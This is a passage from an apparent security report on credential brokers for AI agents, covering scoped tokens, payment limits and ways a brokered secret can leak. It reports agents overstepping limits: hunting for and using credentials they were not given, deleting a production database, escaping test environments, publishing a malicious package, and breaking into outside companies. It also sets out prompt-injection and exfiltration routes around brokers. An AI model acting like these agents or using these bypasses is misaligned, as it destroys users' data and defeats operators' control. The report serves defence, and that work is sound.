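The brokered figures of two hours and 300 requests cover only one session, so they can understate the company's exposure. Suppose the planted instruction is in a file that the agent reads every time it opens the repository. If the developer runs three sessions on each of the 64 working days before the key expires, the attacker could get up to 192 sessions, or 384 hours and 57,600 requests. The total would be lower if some attempts failed, since the attacker has to take over the agent again in each session.

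The number of requests is also a poor measure of harm. If copying a repository takes one request and deleting it takes another, an attacker can copy and delete all 40 repositories with 80 requests, well within the limit of 300. The broker has removed about 36,000 of every 36,001 requests, yet the company can still lose all its code in a few minutes. The company would do better to give the agent a key that can't delete anything.

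### Why outsiders lose more than misaligned agents

Many outside attackers want a key they can take away and sell, try against other systems, or save until the victim has stopped looking. With a broker in place, the attacker can act only through the agent, during the session and at the allowed hosts. The model may refuse some requests, and the attacker needs a route out of the sandbox to see the results. Some attackers will still succeed, but an automated campaign that collects keys from thousands of machines and sorts them later gets nothing useful from a placeholder.

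A misaligned agent already has the access that an outside attacker is trying to get. It is in the sandbox, the broker accepts its requests, and its assigned work gives it a reason to use the account. Brokering does prevent it from keeping a key for later, using the key from another machine or giving it to another agent, but an agent that only wants to finish its task in a forbidden way doesn't need to do any of those things.

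Brokering can also help indirectly, because misaligned agents don't always use the credentials their users gave them. In several documented cases, an agent that lacked the access it needed searched for credentials and found somebody's key. If a developer moves every key into a broker and deletes the old copies, there are fewer keys for an agent to find.

No source gives a reliable rate for this behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR picked 18 of them from its own tests because they were interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, so companies that publish more about their models contribute more cases. METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its logs, but it can't rule out worse incidents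 that companies missed or didn't disclose.

### Agents that used credentials meant for something else

The best-known case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane says the agent searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

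PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, all of Railway's keys carried full permissions, including permission to delete production data, and PocketOS got no warning of this when it created the key. The agent sent one request, and within nine seconds it had deleted the production database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the data and patched the part of its service involved.

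Crane was an angry customer when he wrote this, and his explanation of the agent's motives relies on what the agent wrote when he asked it afterwards. That account is weak evidence, because Anthropic found that its models' answers about other incidents changed with the wording of the question.

A broker might have prevented the deletion, depending on how PocketOS had set it up. If the broker had the only copy of the Railway key and didn't attach it during staging work, the agent would have searched for a key and found nothing. If the company had told the broker to attach the key to all requests to Railway, so that agents could manage domains, the deletion would have gone through without any search. And if PocketOS had installed a broker but forgotten to remove the old file, the deletion could still have happened as it did.

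Anthropic has reported similar behaviour among its own staff's agents. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes an agent that was asked to submit a code change on GitHub but wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a GitHub credential it recognised as somebody else's, and used it. A broker with the user's own GitHub credential would have removed the reason to search, but the misplaced credential would have stayed on the internal system until its owner or an administrator removed it.

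Another agent needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack credential on the computer it was running on, where its user had deliberately given it wide access, and posted a question from the user's account to a help bot in a public channel. A broker could have replaced the credential with a placeholder, but the agent could still have posted the message if the broker had been set to attach the real credential to Slack requests. The user needed to decide whether this task should have access to Slack at all.

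Brokering would have helped most in a group of cases from early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of its Mythos Preview model had searched for credentials the company had deliberately withheld from them. In several cases the model obtained such credentials, including some for messaging services and source code, by inspecting other programs running on the same machine. These agents had no permission to use the services, so the secrecy of the credentials was the only obstacle. A broker on separate hardware, or outside a well-built virtual machine containing the agent, would have kept the credentials where the agent couldn't inspect them. If the broker had run as an ordinary program beside the agent, the agent might have been able to inspect it too.

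Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. It was fairly confident that the agents were trying to complete their users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The behaviour became less common, but Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, with internal signs that it was aware they were transgressive.

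### When the credentials belong to strangers

Some agents have used the credentials of organisations unrelated to their work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a closer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

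In the most worrying of the four, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found in the exercise. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its access credentials to the model. Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

A broker for Anthropic's own credentials would not have changed any of this, because the model used other people's. Isolating the test from the internet would have prevented it. But a broker at the security company could have made a large difference. If the scanner had run unknown packages with only a placeholder credential, Mythos 5 would have received a string that didn't work from outside. It might still have sent requests through the scanner while the package was running, but it couldn't have used the credentials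 elsewhere.

To Anthropic, Mythos 5 was a misaligned agent with a task and a session, but to the security company it was an outsider with a stolen key. Brokering protects well against an outsider with a stolen key and poorly against an agent that already has a session, so an organisation can benefit from it even if the agent belongs to someone else.

The other incidents only partly support this. An internal research model broke into one company partly by using credentials it read from an exposed debugging page. A broker might have kept those credentials off the page, but the model also attacked the company's database through a flaw in the application. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and extracted credentials from it. Across the incidents, the weaknesses that the models exploited included access without a password and weak passwords,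 and brokering does not prevent an attacker from guessing a service's password.

Anthropic at first described these events as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe or worse, which suggests that such incidents are rare. However, the models in these tests were attacking systems on instruction and without the safeguards of the released products.

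OpenAI's agents behaved similarly in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* puts the number of other services at four or more and reports that the agents used these services to relay and store data. If the owners had kept those credentials only in a broker, the agents would have found nothing to use. A broker at OpenAI would not have protected them. Axios also reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and reached credentials for several internal systems. An administrator may be able to access a broker too.

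### What to do about keys that an agent finds

Telling an agent to use only its assigned accounts has a limited effect. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in real systems could be quite different.

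DataRobot recommends closing the direct route out of the sandbox, so that an agent can't use a key it holds without going through the broker. This would stop an agent from using a stray Railway key if Railway wasn't on the list of allowed hosts. It gives less protection against a stray GitHub key if the sandbox is allowed to reach GitHub. A broker that overwrites the authentication header, as Docker's does, would replace the stray key with the user's own. A broker that only substitutes placeholders might forward the stray key unchanged, because the request contains no placeholder to replace.

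Operators can also use agents' tendency to search for credentials. Hartman's design plants fake credentials where an agent might look. If the agent uses one, the broker revokes all of the agent's credentials and alerts the security team. The alert goes out only if the agent tries a fake credential. At PocketOS, the agent found a real one, and nine seconds would have been too short for anyone to respond to an alert.

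## Limiting what an agent can do with a brokered credential

A key without permission to delete storage volumes would have saved PocketOS's database. The service can enforce such limits by issuing a credential with narrow permissions and refusing any request outside them, or the broker can inspect each request and block those that exceed the limits. A limit built into the credential still applies if someone steals the credential. A broker's limit covers only the requests that pass through the broker, but it works even when the service offers no narrow credentials.

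### Six limits and what each one stops

Hartman's draft standard for credential brokers contains a sample request from an agent that needs to post a weekly summary in a company's Slack. The agent specifies the service (Slack), the action (`chat.postMessage`), the channel (`#engineering`) and a lifetime of 60 seconds. If it had the user's Slack credential instead, it could read and post wherever the user can.

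A destination limit, such as the host list in OpenAI's vault, restricts which hosts may receive the credential, but not what the agent does inside Slack.

An operation limit restricts what the agent can ask the host to do. In a web request, the method gives the type of action (GET usually reads and DELETE deletes), the path names the resource, and the parameters supply the details. A rule that allows only Slack's `chat.postMessage` stops the agent from reading private conversations. The channel is one of the parameters, so a broker has to read those too to keep the agent in `#engineering`. Some services accept every operation at one address with the same method, so a rule based on method and path can't distinguish reading a record from deleting a database.

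Limits on amount or rate, such as one message per session or $80 per order, stop bulk copying, spam and repeated charges. They don't help when a single request does all the damage, as happened at PocketOS, so deletions need a much lower limit than reads, perhaps zero.

If a credential has a short lifetime, it can expire before a thief uses it. Hartman relies on this more than on cancellation, because services store earlier authorisation decisions for a while and may keep accepting a cancelled credential. The draft's credentials can't be renewed, so the agent has to apply for a new one each time, but a compromised agent can do this too.

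A holder limit ties the credential to one client's cryptographic key, so a copy is useless without that key. The draft applies this limit to its proxy credentials.

With human approval, the broker holds a request until a person accepts it. Hartman sorts requests into three tiers. The broker approves routine ones itself, in under 10 milliseconds. It sends unusual ones to a person's phone and refuses them if nobody answers within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. Destructive or administrative requests, such as deleting a production volume, need approval from a person who also passes a strong identity check, for example with a hardware security key. The protection weakens if people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading.

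The draft also lets a compromised agent try to persuade the person who reviews unusual requests, because that person sees the agent's written explanation. Hartman concludes that a persuasive explanation poses no remaining risk because the policy component must ignore it, but this overlooks the reviewer. The reviewer might decide better if shown only the action and its target.

### Exchanging a broad access token for a narrow one

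A broker often starts with an access token that can do far more than the task requires. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade it for a narrower one. Suppose a broker holds a user's access token for a company's calendar and support tickets, and an agent needs only to read the calendar:

1. The broker sends the access token to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens, and proves its own identity.
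2. It names the service where it intends to use the new access token and the permissions it wants, in this case reading the calendar. It can add a credential that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks what it has received and applies its policy for that service.
4. It returns a new access token. The one in the standard's main example is for a single back-end service and expires after 60 seconds.

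A single request can give an agent more access than it needs, because the new access token is meant to carry every requested permission at every requested service. For example, an agent might need to read the calendar and write support tickets. If the broker asks for "read" and "write" at both services in one request, the agent can also change the calendar and read all the tickets. The broker can avoid this by making a separate exchange for each service, requesting only the permission needed there.

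The original access token stays valid after the exchange, so the exchange limits the agent only if the agent never gets the original. Cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the access tokens derived from it. Jones and colleagues warn against letting clients exchange access tokens without proving who they are, since a thief could then trade one stolen access token for others.

The new access token can name only the user, in which case the service can't tell the agent from the user. If the token names both, the service can apply stricter rules to the agent, such as letting the user delete a ticket but preventing the agent from doing so. The original token can also state who may act on the user's behalf, so that the server handling the exchange can refuse requests for any other agent.

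The authorisation server decides whether the new access token is narrower than the old one, because the standard doesn't require it to be. Jones and colleagues suggest restricted permissions and short lifetimes because delegated rights can be abused.

The outside service must also accept what the server issues, and many don't. Posta points out that a company's login system can't exchange its own access token for one that works at GitHub, Slack, Salesforce or Jira. Some services offer their own equivalent. Hartman lists Amazon's AssumeRole, which issues temporary keys under a restricted policy, and short-lived GitHub credentials that cover only chosen repositories. In the earlier example of a company with 40 repositories, a credential limited to one repository would reduce the worst case from 40 deleted repositories to one.

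### Binding an access token to a key

Even a 60-second access token works for anyone who copies it and uses it within those 60 seconds. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, address this with a matched pair of keys. The client signs with a private key that it never sends, and others check its signatures with the public key:

1. The client asks for an access token and includes a proof signed with its private key.
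2. The authorisation server issues an access token tied to the matching public key.
3. For every request to the service, the client signs a new proof. The signature covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the proof with the request and confirms that the access token belongs to this key.

A copy of the access token in a log is then useless on its own. The proof resembles the cryptogram that a phone computes for a card payment, but it covers less, leaving out the body of the request and anything after a question mark in the address. If a service expects the payment amount in the body, the same proof is valid for an order of $10 or $10,000. HTTPS normally stops outsiders from changing the body in transit. A log that records whole requests could still expose an access token together with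 a fresh proof. To reject a second use of that proof, the service would have to remember which proof identifiers it had already seen.

If the private key is in the agent's sandbox with the access token, a thief who can copy one can probably copy the other, a risk that Hartman acknowledges. The operator can instead keep the key outside the sandbox and let the agent only request signatures, as with SSH agent forwarding.

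Whoever controls the agent can then still request signatures. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem in web browsers, where an attacker who runs code inside a legitimate application can have the application's key sign any request. They declare this threat out of scope because there is most likely "no feasible defense" at that level. The attacker can also have the key sign proofs dated in the future and take them, along with the access token, for later use. A service can prevent this later use by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. Key binding is therefore a strong defence against someone who steals a copy of the credential, but it does not limit what a misaligned agent can do during its session.

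Each operator still has to work out how to combine these mechanisms. In a July 2026 draft, Sweeney observes that no current specification defines how access token exchange, key binding and structured authorisation fit together for AI agents.

### All-or-nothing keys and rules at the broker

Many services support none of this. Posta says the vast majority of agents' credentials are long-lived, coarse-grained bearer credentials. Railway's keys, for example, all carried full permissions, according to Crane. With an all-or-nothing key, the operator has to impose any limits before the request reaches the service.

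A broker that attaches credentials can restrict what an agent does with them because it already decrypts each request. For PocketOS, it could have forwarded requests to add or remove a domain and refused everything else. The check is ordinary code that compares fields in the request with a list, so the limit holds even if the model misjudges the situation or a web page persuades it to delete a volume. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a service may have several ways to delete data and may add more.

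The rules engine also needs protection, because the agent writes the text that the engine examines. Hartman requires the policy component to convert each field to a fixed data type before evaluating it, and never to insert the agent's text into a rule, where the engine might execute it.

Short-lived credentials weaken this kind of control. In Hartman's recommended design, the agent receives a credential and calls the service directly, so the broker can check only what the agent declares beforehand. The agent in the Slack example declares that it will post in `#engineering`, but the permission it requests, `channels:write`, names no channel. Unless the service offers a narrower permission, the agent can also write to other channels during the credential's 60-second lifetime. A broker that forwarded every request could check the channel name and block posts to other channels.

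Rules for individual credentials can also miss harm that comes from combining credentials. One agent may be allowed to read customer records and another to send email, and an attacker who controls both can email the records to a stranger. Hartman proposes monitoring for suspicious patterns across agents, but a new installation needs time to collect a baseline of normal activity. Not giving any single agent both abilities is simpler, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls one agent with each ability.

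### How payment companies limit shopping agents

This approach suits purchases well because a card payment already includes an amount and a merchant, and a bank or card network checks the payment before approving it.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes shared payment tokens, which the payments company offers in private preview. The company that runs the shopping agent collects the buyer's payment details and stores them with Stripe. For each purchase, it creates a token tied to one seller, with a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller uses the token to take the payment and sees only limited details, such as the card's brand and last four digits. Stripe enforces the limits when the seller tries to collect. Lago, a billing system that accepts these tokens, doesn't check the limits in advance.

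The limits protect the buyer from the seller more than from the agent. In the sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the caller authenticates with a secret key and sets the maximum amount itself. A model that could use this key freely could create a token with a much higher maximum. The agent company therefore has to take the maximum from something the model can't change, such as an order the buyer has confirmed.

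When Visa issues a payment token for an agent, it binds the token to that agent and to the user's device. The user approves an instruction with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the device unlocks with a fingerprint or a similar check. The agent then requests credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa compares that request with the user's instruction, and later compares the merchant's payment request with the agent's request. The agent must be in Visa's registry, and Visa verifies the agent's signature when the agent retrieves the credentials.

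These comparisons can cover only what the messages contain. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* gives a sample instruction to buy men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, for up to $150. The network can enforce the $150 limit, but it can't check the shoe size because an ordinary card payment request doesn't include it. Matching the merchant also takes work, because the agent and the merchant's bank may use different identifiers for the same shop. Visa notes that a mechanism must link them.

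Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, uses agentic tokens that bind a card to a specific agent, a range of merchants and a policy the user has consented to, according to *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. Because these are network tokens, Mastercard can check the restrictions before the payment reaches the customer's bank. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), from Chargeflow, which sells merchants help with disputed payments, adds that Mastercard records before the sale what the buyer means to buy, and that merchants can check whether a visiting agent is registered.

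Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence of what the user agreed to, in the form of signed statements called mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. A checkout mandate records the details of the purchase and the user's consent, and a payment mandate approves a specific amount. A merchant or payment company can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the mandate, but somebody still has to compare the mandate's terms with the order. tianpan.co gives the design goal as non-repudiation, which means that the signer can't plausibly deny having agreed.

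OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, relies more on human approval. Chargeflow reports that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the card number and that the user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details that the user saw. If a key detail changes, the user must approve the purchase again. For now, only US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan can use it.

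### One shop, $80 and 30 minutes

Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy running shoes. The customer's card has a $5,000 limit and nothing owed on it. The agent could pay with the card number or with a payment token that works at one shop, for up to $80, for 30 minutes. Assume an attacker controls the agent and no fraud filter intervenes.

With the card number, the attacker can spend $5,000 at any shop that accepts the card, and can start again when the customer pays the bill. With the payment token, the most the customer can lose is $80, or 1.6% as much. This assumes that $80 is a total and that the agent can't obtain another payment token:

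| What the agent can use | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| The card number | $5,000 |
| One payment token, $80 in total | $80 |
| One payment token, $80 per payment, one payment a minute | 30 × $80 = $2,400 |
| As many $80 payment tokens as it requests | $5,000, after 63 payment tokens |

The maximum on a Stripe payment token can reset at an optional recurring interval, although Stripe defines it as the amount a seller can capture using the token, which suggests a total. A payment token with an $80 maximum that reset every month for a year would allow $960. The case in the last row is harder to prevent, because an agent that shops regularly needs new payment tokens. Something outside the agent's control, such as a monthly budget or the customer's passkey, has to limit how many payment tokens it gets.

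The agent can also do harm without exceeding any limit. Suppose the shop sells gift cards, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a product review to buy a $79 gift card and send it to the attacker's email address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the card, and the payment passes every check because it goes to the right shop, is under $80, happens within 30 minutes and comes from a registered agent with a valid signature.

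To prevent this purchase, a rule has to restrict which item the agent can buy. Anyone who compared the order with a checkout mandate for one pair of shoes in size 10.5 would see the mismatch, but they would find none if the mandate allowed anything up to $80 at this shop.

An attacker may also influence which shop the agent chooses. ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, warns of fraudulent storefronts designed to exploit how agents select merchants. If the agent chooses such a shop before it requests the payment token, the token is bound to a fraudster even though the binding works as designed. A storefront that attracted 10,000 agents at $80 each would collect $800,000 without exceeding any user's spending limit.

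A bad purchase can also cost the customer more than its price, even with no attacker involved. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If the traveller misses the connection, a cap on the fare doesn't limit the resulting costs.

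### Who pays for the wrong purchase

The payment schemes mostly leave the loss where existing card rules put it, which depends on what the customer claims. This table follows Chargeflow's account:

| The customer's claim | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| "I didn't authorise this," after an authenticated payment through a card network's agent programme | The customer's bank |
| The same claim, after an agent entered card details at an ordinary checkout | The merchant, unless a completed 3-D Secure check shifts the loss to the bank |
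| The agent bought the wrong item or quantity | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and the listing |
| A registered agent made a mistake with an eligible American Express card | American Express protects the cardholder, but its announcement doesn't mention merchants |

AP2 doesn't allocate losses. Under the shopping protocol OpenAI built with Stripe, a seller that accepts a shared payment token still handles refunds and disputes itself. Mastercard's public rules don't mention agents, and the company says it is working with partners on the question of who should pay for an agent's mistake.

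Visa's rulebook of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. But Chargeflow notes that Visa hasn't set a procedure for disputes about agents or explained how a bank should weigh the new rule.

US law treats debit and credit cards differently. According to Goodwin, a consumer who gives an agent the means to make electronic transfers from a bank account is presumed to have authorised them, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The credit card rules also count a payment as authorised if the agent had apparent authority, but they let the consumer dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss. Regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents.

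Some purchases don't fit the networks' categories. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, considers a case where a user gives an instruction and an agent chooses a shop and pays days later. If the network treats the payment as customer-initiated, it expects an identity check that no agent can pass. If it treats the payment as merchant-initiated, it expects an earlier transaction between the customer and the merchant, which may not exist if the agent has only just found the shop.

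These rules give agent companies a weak incentive to set tight limits. The agent company chooses the maximum on a shared payment token and interprets the user's instructions, but the network rules don't make it liable for disputed payments. Customers can still sue it for exceeding its authority, and Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases on their facts. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent company by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

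### The objection that models outgrow their limits

Narrow permissions may stop working as models improve, as Anthropic argued when it moved credentials out of the sandbox. Its engineers were worried about the original design, in which an attacker who obtained the credentials in the sandbox could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to those sessions. Permission to start a session can therefore lead to many other permissions, though it may look modest in a list.

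The agents that sent a message through a calendar invitation and worked out salaries from budget documents are evidence for the objection. Whoever set their permissions had presumably not thought of either route, and a more capable model is likely to find more such routes.

But hiding the credential doesn't solve this problem, since an agent whose calendar credential is in a vault can still edit the invitation. Secrecy and limits prevent different failures. An agent can delete a production database using a Railway key with full permissions, even if the key is perfectly hidden from it. Limiting the key to managing domains prevents that, but if the key leaks, a stranger can take the company's website offline at any time until someone cancels the key.

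The objection is also stronger against some limits than others. Treating read-only access as harmless relies on a prediction about what a model can work out from what it reads, and that prediction may fail with the next model. An $80 limit on total spending, enforced by the payment company, doesn't rely on such a prediction. A more capable agent might find a worse use for the $80, but to spend more it would have to find a flaw in the enforcement or obtain another payment token. Operators can therefore trust limits that cap the damage directly, such as the money an agent can spend or the number of records it can delete, more than limits that only block the most obvious way to cause it.

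## How a brokered secret can still leak or be stolen

A broker's rules about what an agent may do with a credential apply only while the credential stays in the broker. Vendors explain how they keep it there but rarely publish tests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The five researchers, who all work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault, and it passed all 16 of their probes.

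### Sixteen probes of one vault

Corvic's agents run code in a sandbox. To use an outside service, the code names a connector, which is the vault's record of that service and its credential. The vault attaches the credential as a header if the request goes to the connector's own host.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox. One used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it.

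Failing to find a credential proves little by itself, because a sandbox with no network connection would give the same result. The researchers therefore checked that the vault attached a credential when it should. Their code asked GitHub for the current user's details without supplying a credential, and GitHub responded as if the user had logged in. To check that the vault did not attach credentials elsewhere, they contacted three echo sites, which send back whatever headers they receive, and found no credential in the replies. OpenAI's API also refused a request for lack of authentication, even while the GitHub connector was available.

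The researchers also searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed. They tried two internal addresses of the kind cloud providers often use to give machines temporary credentials, and neither responded within six seconds.

| What the probes checked | Probes passed |
|---|---|
| The vault attaches the credential only for the connector's host | 5 of 5 |
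| Environment variables contain no secret | 2 of 2 |
| Files contain no secret | 2 of 2 |
| Unrelated sites do not receive the credential | 2 of 2 |
| The agent's code cannot observe the credential | 2 of 2 |
| The cloud provider's internal addresses are out of reach | 2 of 2 |
| An approved request works | 1 of 1 |

FRED rejected the connector's request because Corvic had set up the connector to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the security probes and describe it as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since nothing leaked and nobody gained access.

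The failure also weakens the FRED experiment, which never showed the vault attaching a working credential. Finding no FRED credential at the echo sites is therefore less informative than the same result for GitHub, where the vault was clearly working.

Sixteen probes are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample of all the ways to extract a credential, 16 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, since 0.83<sup>16</sup> is about 0.05. Kenney and colleagues give no confidence interval because they chose the probes rather than sampling them at random. They did not test redirects between sites, access token renewal, or an approved host controlled by an attacker. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts credentials or separates one customer's from another's.

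The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Someone reuses a stolen long-lived credential | 20 | 8 |
| A credential leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
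| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| An agent finds a credential in its sandbox | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the researchers' opinions. For example, the drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets assumes users switch to connectors, because a vault can't stop anyone from pasting a key into a chat. The two highest remaining scores are more convincing because they count against the product. A vault doesn't reduce a credential's permissions, and an injected instruction can still make the agent misuse an approved connector. To measure the second risk, Kenney and colleagues recommend running an established prompt injection benchmark on an agent that uses the vault.

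### When an approved service sends the credential back

The echo sites in Corvic's test were not approved hosts, so the vault was not supposed to send them the credential. An approved service does receive it and might include it in a reply. For example, a debugging page or error message may quote the request's headers. The broker has already replaced the placeholder with the real credential, so the reply carries that credential into the sandbox and the context window.

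Some brokers search replies for the credential and replace it with the placeholder again. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation of a broker that runs on a developer's own machine, explains why this scrubbing is incomplete:

- **Compressed or large replies.** Varlock scrubs only uncompressed text of up to 2 MB. The program making the request can ask for a compressed reply, so the agent has some control over whether scrubbing happens.
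- **Partial replies.** A program can request part of a file. Varlock leaves such replies unchanged because replacing text could alter their length and prevent the program from reassembling the file.
- **Altered copies.** Varlock looks for an exact match. If a key contains a plus sign and the service returns it as `%2B`, the way web addresses encode that character, the search misses it. It also misses a key that the service has cut short.

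According to Varlock, real services rarely return credentials, but if one does, users should assume the agent can recover the secret. The main countermeasure is to approve a credential only for hosts that don't return it. If a host has both useful operations and a debugging page, limiting the credential to certain paths can exclude the debugging page. A short lifetime and narrow permissions reduce the damage if the credential leaks anyway.

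Operators can test whether a service exposes credentials in its replies by storing a fake credential and looking for it there, as OpenAI's sample does with an echo site. The test should include failed requests, because error messages are a likely place for a header to appear. It can't rule out leaks on untested pages or leaks caused by later changes to the service.

### A broker running as the same user as the agent

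An operating system protects one user's files and programs from other users, but gives much weaker protection between two programs that the same user runs. If a developer starts both a broker and an agent on a laptop, the agent may be able to bypass the broker.

By default, Varlock's broker gives the agent placeholders but doesn't isolate it from the developer's files or other programs' memory. According to Varlock, a determined agent can start a program that the broker doesn't track and use it to fetch the secrets from their original source. Varlock also blocks the agent's requests to reload its rules, so that the agent can't approve its own changes, but it identifies those requests by markers that the agent can remove.

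The Hermes agent's commands run in a Docker container, but its broker, iron-proxy, has a similar weakness on the host machine. The broker keeps real credentials in memory while it works, and Nous Research warns that an attacker running as the same user could read them. The private key of the broker's certificate authority is also on the host. If someone steals the key, the certificate stays valid for ten years unless the operator replaces it by hand.

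This matters most for agents that run directly on a developer's machine, and for agents that look for ways around obstacles, as early versions of Mythos Preview did when they took credentials from other programs. It matters less for a script that prints its environment variables by mistake. Varlock recommends adding a sandbox, container or virtual machine. Running the broker on a separate machine is safer still.

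The operator also has to decide what happens if the broker stops working. By default, Hermes refuses to start a Docker sandbox when the broker is enabled but not running. The operator can change a setting so that Hermes instead logs a warning and starts the sandbox with the real credentials inside. This keeps work going, but it removes the broker's protection without any attack.

### Sending data out through an approved host

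An agent that can't read its GitHub credential can still read the files the credential gives it access to. It needs a route out of the sandbox to send those files to an outsider, and an approved host may provide one. Nous Research gives the example of an agent that hides data in a request to OpenAI's API. The broker logs the request but doesn't block it, because the host is approved.

This becomes theft if an outsider can collect data from the same service. OpenAI tells developers to allow only hosts that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. This standard is hard to meet because many useful services give accounts to anyone. OpenAI's own sample allowlist for installing software includes `github.com`, where an attacker can easily open an account.

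Where the data goes depends partly on whose credential the request carries. If text planted by an attacker gives the agent a key to the attacker's own account, a broker that only substitutes placeholders may forward that key unchanged, and the data goes to the attacker. A broker that overwrites the header sends the data to the user's account instead, though the agent might still post it somewhere public.

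A broker can partly block this route by refusing requests to a brokered host unless they contain the expected placeholder. It can also restrict the path, for example to one private repository. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, adds limits on the size and rate of requests. Those limits slow the copying of a large patient database, but they do little to protect a password, which fits in almost any request.

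Varlock, like Deno, lets the agent connect to any host by default. Users can turn on a strict mode that blocks hosts they haven't listed. Varlock recommends using a sandbox as well, because a program may ignore the instruction to use the broker.

### Reusing a stolen placeholder or session credential

Anyone who can send a request through the broker can use a placeholder, unless the broker also checks who sent the request. The risk from a stolen placeholder therefore depends on who can reach the broker. Microsandbox's default placeholders are guessable, so an attacker may not need to steal one.

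Hermes gives each stored credential its own placeholder and keeps the broker off the local network, so a thief at another computer in the same office can't use a placeholder found in a log. On Linux, however, other containers on the same machine may be able to reach the broker through Docker's default network. A placeholder copied from one container could then work in requests from another container to hosts the broker allows.

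An operator who suspects that placeholders were stolen can replace them, which makes the stolen copies useless. Hermes has a command for this, but its ordinary setup command keeps existing placeholders to avoid interrupting running agents. After a replacement, running agents fail to authenticate until someone restarts their sandboxes.

This risk is more serious when a broker hands out session credentials, which are real but short-lived, because a thief can use them without going through the broker. Hartman rates the theft of these credentials from an agent's memory as a high-severity threat, and his draft counters it by binding each credential to a cryptographic key.

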